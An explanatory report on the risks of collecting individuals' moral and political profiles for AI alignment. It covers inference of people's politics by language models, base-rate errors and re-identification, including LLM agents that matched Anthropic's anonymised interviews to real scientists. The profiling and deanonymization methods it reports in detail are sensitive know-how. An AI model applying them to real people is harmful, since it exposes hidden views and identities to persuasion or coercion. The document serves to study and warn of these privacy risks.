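# Dangers of a global dataset of individual moral and political profiles

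## What is a dataset of moral and political profiles, and why would AI developers collect one?

A dataset of moral and political profiles records, for each person in it, what that person thinks is right and how they think their society should be run. Political parties, pollsters and governments have long kept such records. More recently, the companies and universities that build and study artificial intelligence have started collecting them too, because they want AI systems to respect their users' values and must first find out what those values are.

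Alignment is the field's name for this work of making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Much of it now concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model learns from a vast quantity of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers then train it further to behave as an assistant, often by showing people several answers to one request, asking which is best, and adjusting the model to make answers like that one more likely. They also write down their intentions. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, does so in the Model Spec, which defines how the company wants its models to behave, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025).

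People's politics become relevant because users ask AI models for more than sums and recipes. They also ask whether to take a new job or how to handle a conflict with a friend. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) gives these two examples and points out that any reply to such a question reflects some set of values. The same is true of replies to questions about abortion and immigration, where declining to take a side is also a choice that some users will resent.

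So an AI system will reflect somebody's values. Developers could supply their own, or they could use values elicitation, which means asking people, by survey, comparison task or interview, what they value and how they think AI should behave. OpenAI makes a democratic argument for elicitation. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) starts from the position that no one person or institution should settle ideal AI behaviour for everybody, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents public feedback as a way to keep humanity in control of how AI behaves.

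There is an empirical argument as well, which is harder to dismiss as public relations. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people talk to 21 language models and rate the answers. Among their US participants, even the most popular model came top only 45% of the time when it appeared beside a few rivals. It also mattered who did the rating. When the researchers simulated letting 100 white Americans pick one model for everyone, average satisfaction across the population came out higher than when a representative hundred picked, while non-white participants came out worse off. An average can hide who loses. That is the case for pluralistic alignment, which takes account of people's differing values instead of averaging them into one, and it is also a reason to keep track of who said what. (Oddly, the same participants did not agree that value alignment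 matters much. Asked to rate its importance from 0 to 100, they averaged 54, with a wide spread.)

Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that nobody can list every use and output of a general-purpose model, so no developer can reach a fully aligned end state. If they are right, elicitation has no natural stopping point either, because there will always be another situation to ask people about.

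### How much of such a dataset exists

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have built a single worldwide values corpus, meaning a stored collection of elicited values in which each record belongs to one person. Parts of one exist, and the oldest come from social science. The World Values Survey has run in seven waves across more than 120 societies, and AI researchers now use its answers to train and test models. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) still treats standardized surveys as the best source for comparing countries, on the grounds that other sources don't combine broad coverage with demographic details about each respondent. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) describes World Values Survey data as highly sensitive and criticizes earlier alignment work that used it for not discussing privacy.

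A newer project, *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), is subtitled "A Global Dataset for Value Alignment". It draws on the Integrated Values Survey, which merges the World Values Survey with its European counterpart, and samples 2,000 real respondents, 100 from each of 20 countries. A language model received each person's demographic profile and survey answers and wrote imaginary requests to a chatbot. It gave each request two replies, one in keeping with the person's answers and one that took a contrasting stance. This produced about 500,000 synthetic examples, and the same procedure would work on all 156,658 respondents in 92 countries.

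PLURAL's examples are therefore fiction, but fiction that follows real individuals. In a test on five countries, a simple classifier could tell from the synthetic examples which country a respondent came from 78% of the time, against 89% from the original answers and 20% by chance. (That test concerns countries. It does not show that anyone could pick out a respondent.)

Others have collected data from people directly, and PRISM is the most detailed case. OpenAI released the data from its public-input study as a dataset called CA-1, and *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) provides a second dataset from the same participants. Anthropic has published two rounds of interviews, in *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (2025) and *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026).

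| Collection | People | What one person contributed | What the collectors published |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Kirk and colleagues | 1,500, born in 75 countries and living in 38 | Demographics, religion, self-written values, rated conversations with chatbots | Survey answers and conversations, under a code number for each person |
| CA-1, OpenAI | About 1,000, living in 19 countries | Demographics, rankings of chatbot answers, written reasons | The public-input dataset, plus demographic totals |
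| CoVal, Hitzig and colleagues | The same participants | Ratings of criteria for a good answer, and criteria of their own | About 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, and a distilled version |
| Professionals, Anthropic | 1,250, mostly Western | A 10–15 minute interview and a short survey | Interview transcripts |
| Claude users, Anthropic | 80,508, in 159 countries | An interview, in one of 70 languages | Findings and selected quotations |

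PRISM covers morals and politics in the most depth because the researchers steered participants toward these subjects. Participants wrote a short statement of their core beliefs and guiding principles, then talked with chatbots. The researchers asked them to spend some conversations on their own values and some on a subject that divides their community or country. They talked about abortion, religion, gender identity and the Israel–Palestine conflict. In the published files, a code number links every conversation to one person's age, marital status, ethnicity, religion and country of residence. Kirk and colleagues included this link so that other researchers could study who prefers what and fit models to individuals. They checked the text for identifying details and prohibited users of the data from identifying participants, but they concede that someone might still do so.

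Researchers can also add to records like these over time. The original survey covered a single month in 2023. Two years later, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the participants, from 52 countries, for a new experiment. With their consent, the team linked the new conversations and judgements to the old profiles and released them, so the records of those 530 people now span two years.

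OpenAI's study focused more closely on chatbot behaviour. Each participant saw between five and twenty prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. The prompts included questions about whether universal basic income would help the US economy and about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. OpenAI found that people agreed about 80% of the time with a model that ranked the same answers by the Model Spec. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, and OpenAI adopted some changes as a result. A person's written reasons for preferring one answer on basic income over another will often give a fair idea of where that person stands, even though the ranking task did not include a form about party or faith.

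In Anthropic's studies, a version of Claude conducts the interviews, following a set plan and adapting its questions to the replies. The professionals talked about AI in their work, and the Claude users talked about what they hope and fear from AI. Neither study set out to record political opinions, and the 80,508 interviews about AI should not be described as political profiles, but people do volunteer a good deal about themselves. One software engineer in Ukraine said that programming skills learned with Claude had led to a job that brings deferment from military mobilization. Anthropic published that remark with only an occupation and a country, after a manual check for identifying details, but a government might want to link such information to a name.

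By Anthropic's count, 13.1% of the interviewees raised surveillance or privacy as a concern about AI. The share ranged from 7% in East Asia to 17% in Western Europe.

Most of these collections are small compared with a national register, but their creators plan to continue this work. Hitzig and colleagues hope their work will motivate larger and more representative datasets, and OpenAI wants to include more people and perspectives.

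### What Anthropic may do with an interview

Published quotations are a small part of what people told the interviewer. Use of the rest is governed by Anthropic's *Supplemental Anthropic Interviewer Privacy Policy*, which covers participants' responses, account data, and details such as timestamps and session identifiers. Anthropic may use all of this for research, for model training, and to improve its products and models. It may combine the answers with other data from the person's account for aggregated analysis, and share them with selected outsiders, such as external researchers or journalists. The policy also lists promoting Anthropic's services as a purpose and mentions a duty to cooperate with authorities.

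Anthropic's help article *Anthropic Interviewer sessions completed after March 23, 2026* adds that sharing with outsiders must respect the choices the participant made during the session. It describes the account data that the company joins to the answers as aggregated, privacy-preserving summaries of how the person uses Claude. It also says that Anthropic may analyse a person's answers from several studies together to see how views change, and that staff with a need to know can see the data.

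These terms permit sharing with journalists, but that is not evidence that anyone has shared. The help article also doesn't cover the December 2025 interviews, which have a separate notice. Anthropic told participants at the time that it would treat their answers as "Feedback" under its general privacy policy and use what it learned to improve its models. But the company does relate what people say to what they do. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2 December 2026) examined how the wellbeing of about 2,000 Claude users relates to their use of AI, and found that how people approached AI tended to be more informative about their wellbeing than how much they used Claude.

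### One record in three forms

An invented record makes it easier to see what the different kinds of publication give away. Suppose that an interviewer asks a woman how AI should behave, and she answers:

> I run the only pharmacy in a valley town of about four thousand people. I was brought up Catholic and stopped going to Mass years ago. I think the abortion law here is cruel, but I'd never say so across the counter. If a girl asks an AI where the nearest clinic is, it should tell her without preaching.

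That is the raw interview. A program could turn it into a structured profile:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | 20417 |
| Age and sex | 45–54, female |
| Occupation | Pharmacist, owner |
| Place | Rural town, under 5,000 people |
| Religion | Catholic upbringing, not practising |
| Abortion law | Strongly opposes present restrictions |
| Open about this view? | No, hides it at work |
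| Wish for AI | Give the clinic's address without moral comment |
| Likely vote | Centre-left, 71% confidence (inferred) |

Her answer also adds one to a group count. Of the 1,212 people in her country who took the interview, 431 want an AI to tell users where the nearest clinic is.

The interview doesn't name the speaker, but anyone who knows the valley can tell who she is. The structured version loses her wording but is more useful to a stranger because a computer can search it. Someone with a million such rows could, in a second, list every pharmacist who secretly opposes the abortion law. The last row also contains something she never said. Here, a profile means one person's moral and political views, whether that person stated them or someone else inferred them. A guess about her vote could hurt her just as much if it were wrong.

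The count is an aggregate: a figure or summary about a group that is meant to reveal nothing about any one member. With 431 people behind it, it tells a reader very little about her, and it may be all that a developer needs to decide what the chatbot should do. ("Meant to" is there because small groups and repeated counts can give people away.)

Real collections can mix these forms. PRISM's public files contain the first two. Anthropic published the professionals' interviews raw, while for the Claude users it published counts alongside raw excerpts. Even a collector that publishes only counts has still gathered the data behind them. Anthropic gathered 80,508 interviews to produce the Claude user counts.

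The full version of CoVal lists rated criteria for each prompt. Some of these record only one person's opinion, because participants never saw the criteria that others wrote in, so each of those was rated only by its author. The distilled version keeps at most four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. For the Senegal question, the full list includes a request for relevant Islamic context and another for no religious commentary unless the user asks, but the distilled list includes neither.

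The summary predicted a crowd's preferences about as well as the full version. Hitzig and colleagues had people rank three answers to each of 140 prompts. Scores from the full version matched the crowd's order on 75% of pairs, and scores from the summary matched it on 76%. The researchers also warn that the summary often reflects the dominant perspectives in the pool, so it may leave out the people whose views pluralistic alignment is meant to include.

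### Three dangers

Misuse by the holder or a buyer does not require a break-in. The pharmacist agreed to help improve a chatbot, but the organisation that collected her answers, or one that bought or received them, could use them for something else without her agreement. For example, a political campaign might pick out lapsed Catholics in rural towns and write to each of them in the terms most likely to persuade that person.

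Loss of control means that her record reaches someone the holder never meant to have it. A thief may copy the database, an employee may take it home, a court may order the company to hand it over, or a stranger may identify her interview in a file that the collectors published in good faith. Terms of use can forbid identifying participants, as PRISM's do, but nobody can retrieve every copy of a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

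Coercion is the use of power over the people in the data. For example, the ministry that licenses pharmacies could learn what a pharmacist thinks of a law and tell her that it knows. Or an authority could make the interview compulsory, so that she must either reveal her view or lie about it. Coercion can follow a sale or theft of the data, but neither is necessary if the government holds the data or can give orders to whoever does.

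## How much of a person's politics and values can be inferred without asking?

A campaign or ministry that wanted to know the pharmacist's politics might not need her interview. It could try attribute inference, which means working out an undisclosed fact about a person from other data, such as what she buys, clicks on or writes. The better this works, the less a values corpus adds to what a determined stranger could already find out.

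### From Likes to language models

In 2013, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel published a well-known early demonstration using Facebook Likes, the clicks with which users mark pages and posts they approve of. According to *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, they began with a table of 55,000 Likes that had a 1 wherever a user had clicked. They reduced it to 100 components with singular value decomposition, which replaces many overlapping columns with a few combined ones. For example, people who like one country singer tend to like others, so a single component can represent a whole cluster of Likes. They then used the 100 numbers to predict the users' characteristics.

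Other researchers extended the approach. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from Likes and status updates, with a correlation of up to 0.43, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices* describes a study that used models trained on Likes to predict religion and political views from search queries. A meta-analysis cited in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* found moderate correlations for personality, between 0.29 and 0.40.

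All of these methods need labelled users, meaning people for whom the researcher knows both the clicks and the trait. Someone who has a million people's Likes but doesn't know any of their party memberships can't train a model to predict party membership. The need for labelled users used to prevent most amateurs from using these methods.

Language models remove the obstacle because their training on web text has already exposed them to the words, hobbies and complaints that go with each kind of politics. The user only has to ask in plain English. For example, *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse* (2026) prints a prompt that asks a model to read a forum member's posts and fill in a form with the person's leaning (left, right or unknown), a confidence level, a few examples as evidence, and whom the person criticizes or supports. The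 completed form looks much like the pharmacist's structured profile.

Chatbot companies have even better material, since their users write to the model directly. In an experiment from *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), a scripted user gave an opinion on one political topic and then asked the assistant to place them on a political scale from 0 to 10. The assistants treated the opinion as a sign of the user's general political identity. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) adds that sensitive details in everyday chats can together reveal things users do not expect.

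### Guessing a party from ordinary posts

In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested language models on people whose politics the researchers already knew. One group came from Debate.org, a site where two members argued for and against a proposition. The researchers used 22,265 arguments by 3,511 members who had named their party (1,776 Republicans and 1,735 Democrats). The member who started each debate chose one of 23 categories for it, and the researchers counted debates in every category except "Politics" as general.

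Reddit has no field for party, so the researchers inferred it from where people commented. They took people who had commented on the most popular posts in either r/Conservative or r/democrats, two of the site's forums, dropped anyone whose comments had a negative average score, and drew 1,000 at random from each side. To check the labels, five human readers classified users from sampled comments. They matched the labels 85% of the time on average and 92% by majority vote. The researchers then collected up to 100 recent comments per person from other forums. After cleaning, 1,992 people remained.

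Two models then guessed each author's party from one text at a time and gave a confidence from 1 to 5. Each text was either the author's side of one debate or all of the author's comments in one subreddit. The models were GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller Meta model that anyone can download.

Lee and colleagues report the results as F1 scores. For the label "Republican", precision is the share of people with that label who really are Republicans, and recall is the share of Republicans who receive it. F1 combines the two:

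F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. The reported score is the average of the F1 scores for each party. With 1,000 people on each side, a model that classifies 800 on each side correctly has a precision, recall and F1 of 0.8, while tossing a coin gives about 0.5.

Single texts revealed little about their writers' politics. GPT-4o scored 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, and Llama scored 0.619 and 0.534. But most people write more than one text, and the researchers tried three ways of combining the guesses. Suppose a model makes five guesses about one woman, three Republican with confidence 1, 1 and 2, and two Democratic with confidence 4 and 5.

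- A majority vote makes her a Republican, by three to two.
- A confidence-weighted average counts each Republican guess as 1 and each Democratic guess as 0. The result is 4 ÷ 13, or 0.31, which rounds down to Democratic.
- The maximum-confidence method holds a vote among only the most confident guesses. Here that is the single 5, so she is a Democrat.

The maximum-confidence method did best in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, site and type of text. On Reddit comments outside politics, it raised GPT-4o's F1 from 0.606 per text to 0.799 per user, almost as high as the 0.829 from the same users' comments in political forums. The gain was smaller on Debate.org, from 0.619 to 0.685, though the method needed only about 30% of each person's texts.

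Some of the material classed as "outside politics" is arguably political. An argument about abortion counts as general if it was filed under "Health", and "abortion" and "tax" were among the words associated with confident guesses. So were "Tesla" in forums about cars and "Taylor Swift" in forums about music. On Debate.org, arguments about religion gave 0.742, close to the 0.750 for politics, while sports, fashion and movies gave much less. Lee and colleagues reran the test after removing texts that a trained classifier had flagged as political, and report that accuracy remained strong.

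Conventional classifiers trained on labelled examples scored at most 0.612 per text on Debate.org and 0.579 on Reddit. GPT-4o scored higher without any training for the task.

These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy. Everyone in the sample had either stated their party or won approval in a partisan forum, and the models chose between only two answers. A moderate who says little about politics, or a voter in a country with nine parties, would be harder to classify.

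The figures are also out of date, because both models come from 2024 and nobody appears to have published a repeat with current ones. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides the nearest evidence, and its current version uses Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. The party the model inferred from the transcripts matched people's own reports about as closely as those reports matched each other two weeks apart (a rank correlation of 0.96 in both cases). The model did somewhat less well on ideology, at 0.87 against 0.95. This is an easier task than Lee's, because the interviewer asked directly about race, policing and other public issues.

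### Predicting answers to new questions

A profile contains many details more specific than a person's party. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could infer such details from a person's other answers. They built a dataset called IndieValueCatalog from the World Values Survey answers of 93,279 people, rewriting each possible answer to 253 questions as a statement, such as "I don't believe in life after death". Given up to 200 statements that matched one person's answers, a model had to pick that person's statement on 39 other questions. In the simpler version of the task, which merges similar answers, the leading models of 2024 got 55 to 65% right.

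GPT-4o scored slightly under 65% after reading 200 of a person's own answers. Giving everybody the world's most common answer scores 65%, and random choice scores 45%.

Later tests with little information about each person had no better results. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared four models with a simple lookup based on demographics. None beat the lookup's score of 58.9% on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, and they scored 14 to 22 points below the lookup on the World Values Survey. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) found that models predict a country's answers on religiosity and gender roles better than its answers on institutional trust and democracy.

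Inferring values from a piece of writing is also hard, partly because people disagree about the right answer. In *Whose Values?* (2025), two people's judgements of which values a social media post expresses had an average rank correlation of only 0.20, and GPT-4o's agreement with people was lower, at 0.165. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) used sentences from news articles and manifestos, and about half of the sentences had no value label. Supplying the whole document did not consistently help language models that had not been trained for the task.

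Long interviews changed how much a model could infer about a person. Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 different amounts of information about each participant and had it answer 150 General Social Survey questions as that person would. They withheld the person's answer to each target question and removed survey questions that the interviewer had already asked in nearly the same words. The two columns below come from different surveys with different numbers of answer options, so comparisons between columns don't mean much.

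| What the predictor had | World Values Survey, Jiang and colleagues | General Social Survey, Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 45% | 35% |
| The most common answer among other people | 65% | 59% |
| The person's demographics | 60% | 60% |
| The person's other survey answers | 63% | 69% |
| A two-hour interview | – | 69% |
| Interview and other survey answers | – | 73% |
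| The person's own answers on another occasion | – | 80% |

The demographics in Park's study included ideology and party, but they made the model only about one point more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. A stranger who has correctly guessed someone's party therefore still has most of the profile to find out. The interview and survey answers together closed 65% of the gap between the accuracy of the demographic prediction and people's consistency with their own answers. An interview much shorter than two hours may be enough, because accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers randomly removed 80% of the transcript.

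Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, are more sceptical of such simulations. Much of the disagreement comes from their method, which subtracts the average answer first. If people on average give a policy 40 points out of 100 and one man gives it 70, the extra 30 is the part that would interest someone profiling him. Across four datasets, the squared correlation between predicted and actual deviations was between 1.8% and 10.8%, and guessing the average for everyone beat the language model every time. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the older GPT-4.1.

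Most of the descriptions in those datasets covered demographics, personality, cognitive tests and economic preferences, which have little to do with many of the questions. The model recovered roughly a quarter of people's stable, question-specific views on questions about support for policies, but less than a hundredth on other subjects. Political opinions seem to be among the easier things to infer about a person if the material is relevant.

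### Rare views and false labels

Lee and colleagues tested nearly equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. Views that get people into trouble are usually less common, and when a view is rare, a test that does well on balanced groups can flag more people wrongly than correctly. Suppose 1% of a million people hold some view, and a test is right 80% of the time for holders and non-holders alike. The test would correctly flag 8,000 holders and wrongly flag 198,000 non-holders.

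| | Hold the view | Do not hold it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,000 | 198,000 | 206,000 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 792,000 | 794,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 4 in 100 of the flagged people hold the view. Even if the test were right 99% of the time, only half of the people it flagged would hold the view (9,900 of 19,800).

Whether these errors matter to the list's owner depends on what the list is for. An advertiser loses a few cents on each wrong address and still has a list with four times the usual share of people who hold the view. An official who wants to catch as many of those people as possible may be willing to question 198,000 others who don't hold it. The errors harm the people wrongly questioned, and it is hard to see how any of them could prove that they don't hold the view.

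People whose views cross the usual political lines are also more likely to be mislabeled, because simulations tie attitudes too closely to ideology. Among Park's participants, the average correlation between political or social attitudes and ideology was 0.26. In the simulations, it was 0.43 when the model had the interviews and 0.57 when it had only demographics. If a model had only the information that the pharmacist is a rural woman with a Catholic upbringing, it might well list her as a supporter of the abortion law.

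A model can also misjudge people's values because of what they leave unsaid. *AI and My Values* (2026) had a language model infer people's values from casual chats, then showed them the result beside a chart from a standard survey. Three quarters thought the survey chart described them better. One participant had never talked about a certain value, and the model treated this as a sign that he did not hold it. Its explanation was so fluent that he began to doubt his own position.

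### What a corpus would add

People who want to build a values corpus could rightly argue that, for some people and some facts, it adds little risk because anyone can infer the same views from what is already online. An American who argues on Reddit every day under a traceable name has probably already revealed which party they support, and one more record of it changes little. But a corpus also contains things that can be inferred only poorly or not at all.

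People's own answers reveal more about their views than a model's predictions do. Ahn and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the same people's answers from about four weeks earlier. The earlier answers recovered 58% of their stable, question-specific views, against about 10% for the model. Confirmed answers also largely avoid the base-rate problem. If people answered honestly, a search for the 10,000 who hold a view would return close to 10,000 names, without the 198,000 false matches.

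Asking can also reveal people's reasons. PRISM's participants wrote out their guiding principles, and OpenAI's participants explained their rankings. Somebody who knows that the pharmacist thinks the law is cruel, and that she hides this at work, has more to use in persuading or threatening her than somebody who only has a guess at her vote that is 71% likely to be right.

Lee's method also covers only people who have left a trail of comments, and the pharmacist has never said any of this in public. In a sample reply from the materials of *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), a chatbot doesn't guess a participant's politics because the conversation contained nothing political. An interviewer who asks about values gets an answer from people like the pharmacist. They include many who keep quiet on purpose, whom exposure would presumably harm most.

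The most far-reaching addition is labelled data, which the Likes researchers needed and most snoops lacked. When Jiang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on survey records, its accuracy on people outside the training set rose from 54 to 75%. A cruder method scored 74% by finding the respondents whose known answers best matched a person's and copying the majority answer among them. It requires only the records, not a language model. Park and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews and answers. Its score rose from 69.0 to 75.2%, while a version trained with demographics alone reached just 62.2%.

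Training does not always help. Two models that Ahn and colleagues examined became worse at telling individuals apart after fine-tuning. In the same two datasets, though, a simple statistical model that had learned from other participants' answers to the target question explained two to three times as much of people's deviations as the untrained language model did. The difference may depend on whether the training data include the question a snoop wants answered. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes a model trained on General Social Survey records that predicted missing answers well but did less well on questions never included in the survey. Existing surveys therefore already expose people to some of this risk, and each new question in a values corpus would add to it. Even people who refused to take part are exposed if someone has a few facts about them from elsewhere.

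Old records can also become more revealing as models improve. Park and colleagues ran 50 participants' interviews from 2024 through a series of OpenAI models, using the same prompt each time. Accuracy rose by five points from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol.

Deleting the records would not necessarily undo this. Park's participants may withdraw at any time, and the researchers have promised to honour requests for removal, as best they can, for 25 years after the study. Removal works for a simulation that has to read the transcript before each answer. But a model trained on the transcripts keeps what it learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, until its owner retrains or destroys it. Even retraining without one woman's record would not protect her much. Park's trained model scored 75.2% on people whose answers were not in its training data, so anyone who still had a good description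 of her could keep predicting her answers with a model trained on everybody else's.

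## If names are removed, can the people still be identified?

Collectors usually protect a record by removing the name. PRISM's files have code numbers instead of names, and Anthropic redacted some details before it published the professionals' interviews. The remaining danger is re-identification, which means linking a record without a name to the person it describes.

### How many details single out one person

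A record without a name still contains quasi-identifiers, which are details such as age, town and occupation that don't identify anyone on their own but can when combined. The information they provide is measured in bits, and each bit halves the number of people the record could describe. The world has about 8 billion people and 2³³ is roughly 8.6 billion, so 33 bits are enough to single out anyone alive.

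A detail that is true of a fraction *p* of people provides log₂(1/*p*) bits of information. The pharmacist's town has about 4,000 inhabitants, or one in 2 million of the world's population, so its name would provide about 21 bits. Picking her out of the 4,000 takes another 12 bits, and she runs the only pharmacy, so those two facts are enough to identify her.

Her structured profile leaves out the town's name, which makes her harder to identify. Suppose 2,000 pharmacists in her country own a shop in a town that small. If half are women, a quarter of those women are between 45 and 54, and a third of that group are lapsed Catholics, about 80 people fit the profile. A reader would need roughly six more bits of information to identify her.

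Exact dates of birth make people much easier to identify than age bands do. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's estimate from 2000 that postcode, sex and date of birth single out about 87% of Americans. This is plausible because 365 birthdays, 80 birth years and two sexes give roughly 58,400 combinations, so in a postcode area of 9,000 people, most share their combination with no one else.

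Moral and political answers are quasi-identifiers too, and people with unusual opinions are easier to single out than everyone else. A yes-or-no question provides at most one bit of identifying information on average, which happens when people split evenly. If 90% say yes, the average falls to 0.47 bits, but each of the 10% who say no reveals 3.3 bits. Someone with a view that one person in a hundred holds reveals 6.6 bits.

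When answers are correlated, they reveal less together than the sum of what each reveals alone. If two questions each split people evenly but 80% answer both the same way, the second adds only 0.72 bits to the first. Political answers overlap a good deal, so it would be wrong to count one bit per question. Still, the World Values Survey data that Jiang and colleagues used covered 253 questions. If each added just a fifth of a bit to the ones before it, the total would be about 50 bits, so a full set of answers is almost certainly unique.

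### From a unique record to a name

A unique record of someone's values doesn't identify anyone by itself. Linking it to a person takes outside information that shares details with the record and also leads to that person, just as police need another print to compare before they can put a name to a fingerprint.

The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also distinguishes between being unique in a dataset and being identified. Its *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* gives an invented table of six hospital patients with COVID-19. Four of them have an age band, or a combination of age and area, that nobody else in the table has. That alone doesn't reveal who they are. But if the table covers the first week of the pandemic, when few young people were in hospital, a news story might be enough to identify the patient in their twenties.

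The best-known attack of this kind used film ratings. In 2006 Netflix published the ratings of 500,000 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) compared these ratings with public reviews on the Internet Movie Database. They looked for people who had given similar scores to the same films, allowing for some errors in the scores. An obscure film helps identify a person more than a popular one does, for the same reason that a rare opinion provides more bits of identifying information. Narayanan and Shmatikov found the Netflix records of known users and uncovered their apparent political preferences.

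Linking people's public reviews to their private ratings did harm because it exposed what they had chosen not to share. Someone who states mild opinions under their own name and franker ones to an interviewer could be exposed in a similar way.

For years afterwards, such attacks needed either two neatly structured tables or a skilled investigator with hours to spare. Neither is needed with AI agents, which are language models that can use tools, such as web search, and work through a task in many steps. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that agents outperformed the older method even on the Netflix data. Given very few clues per person, agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for classical matching.

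### The Anthropic interviews

Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in December 2025, including 125 with scientists. The interviewer began these 125 by asking about a recent research project, from the first idea to the final result. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) tested whether an agent could find the projects. Twenty-four of the scientists mentioned published work. The agent rated seven of its matches as very high confidence, and Li accepted six of them after checking by hand. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

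Linking an interview to a paper with five authors leaves five possible interviewees, but some of the interviews matched theses, which have one author. In several interviews, people gave the revealing details gradually, in answers to follow-up questions. Li says in Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* that people "may not fully realize what they have shared".

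Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the release to suggest taking the dataset down and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to the public release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The company then clarified the dataset's description, and had done nothing further by 8 January 2026.

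This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic published without permission. It is less convincing on whether participants understood what they had agreed to, because the interviewer told those in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them. A spokesperson told Northeastern that Anthropic follows rigorous de-identification protocols in research where people expect anonymity.

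In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists. It proposed names for 11, but two conflicted with details in the transcripts, which leaves nine, or 7% of the 125. Neither team could confirm its matches, because neither had a list of the participants' real names.

Later work on the whole set shows how much the number of re-identifications depends on how matches are checked. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) judged 53 of the 1,250 interviews re-identifiable. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li examined all 1,250 and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%.

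### Tests with known answers

To measure accuracy properly, Lermen and colleagues used people whose identities they already knew, because these users of the technology forum Hacker News had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, then tested whether a system could match each of 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right account.

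Recall is the share of people whose account the system finds, and precision is the share of its matches that are correct. The system may decline to answer, so it can raise its precision by claiming fewer matches. The table shows recall at 90% precision for a search that only compares how similar the texts are, and for one in which a language model also reasons about the most likely candidates.

| Accounts to choose from | Text similarity only | With reasoning |
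|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 90% |
| 100 | 74% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 63% |
| 89,000 | 27% | 55% |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | 12% | 45% |
| 100 million (extrapolated) | 0% | 27% |

With reasoning, recall falls by about nine points each time the pool grows tenfold. An adaptation of the Netflix attack identified 0.1% of people in the full pool.

LinkedIn profiles list employers and degrees, which records of people's values might not include. Lermen and colleagues ran another test on data closer to opinions. They took 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films in several forums, split each person's comments into two artificial accounts, and kept only what the person thought of each film. When the two accounts shared one film, the system matched 3.1% of people at 90% precision. When they shared ten or more, it matched 48.1%.

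These conditions favour the attacker. People who publicly link their accounts are probably less careful than people who want to stay hidden, as the researchers acknowledge. In these tests every person also had a match waiting to be found, whereas many people in a values corpus would have no trace online. If a share π of the people have a match, then:

precision = π × correct ÷ (π × correct + π × wrong + (1 − π) × false)

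Suppose a system gives the right name for 50% of people who have a match, a wrong name for 2% of them, and a name for 1% of people who have no match. If everybody has a match, 96% of the names it gives are right. If one person in a hundred has a match, only 33% are right. An attacker can compensate by keeping only the most certain matches. On Reddit accounts split by date, Lermen and colleagues estimate that their system would still find about 9% of people who have a match, with 90% of its names right, even if only one person in 10,000 had a match.

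Real interviews offered no confirmed identities to check guesses against, so Wen and Li used synthetic ones. They took 822 people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to public web pages, and had a language model write an interview for each in the style of Anthropic's interviews. Human judges could not tell these from real interviews. The five best set-ups identified the right person in 47 to 48% of cases. Three models that anyone can download identified 15 to 28% without web search, using only what they had learned in training. These rates would presumably be much lower for people with no public pages.

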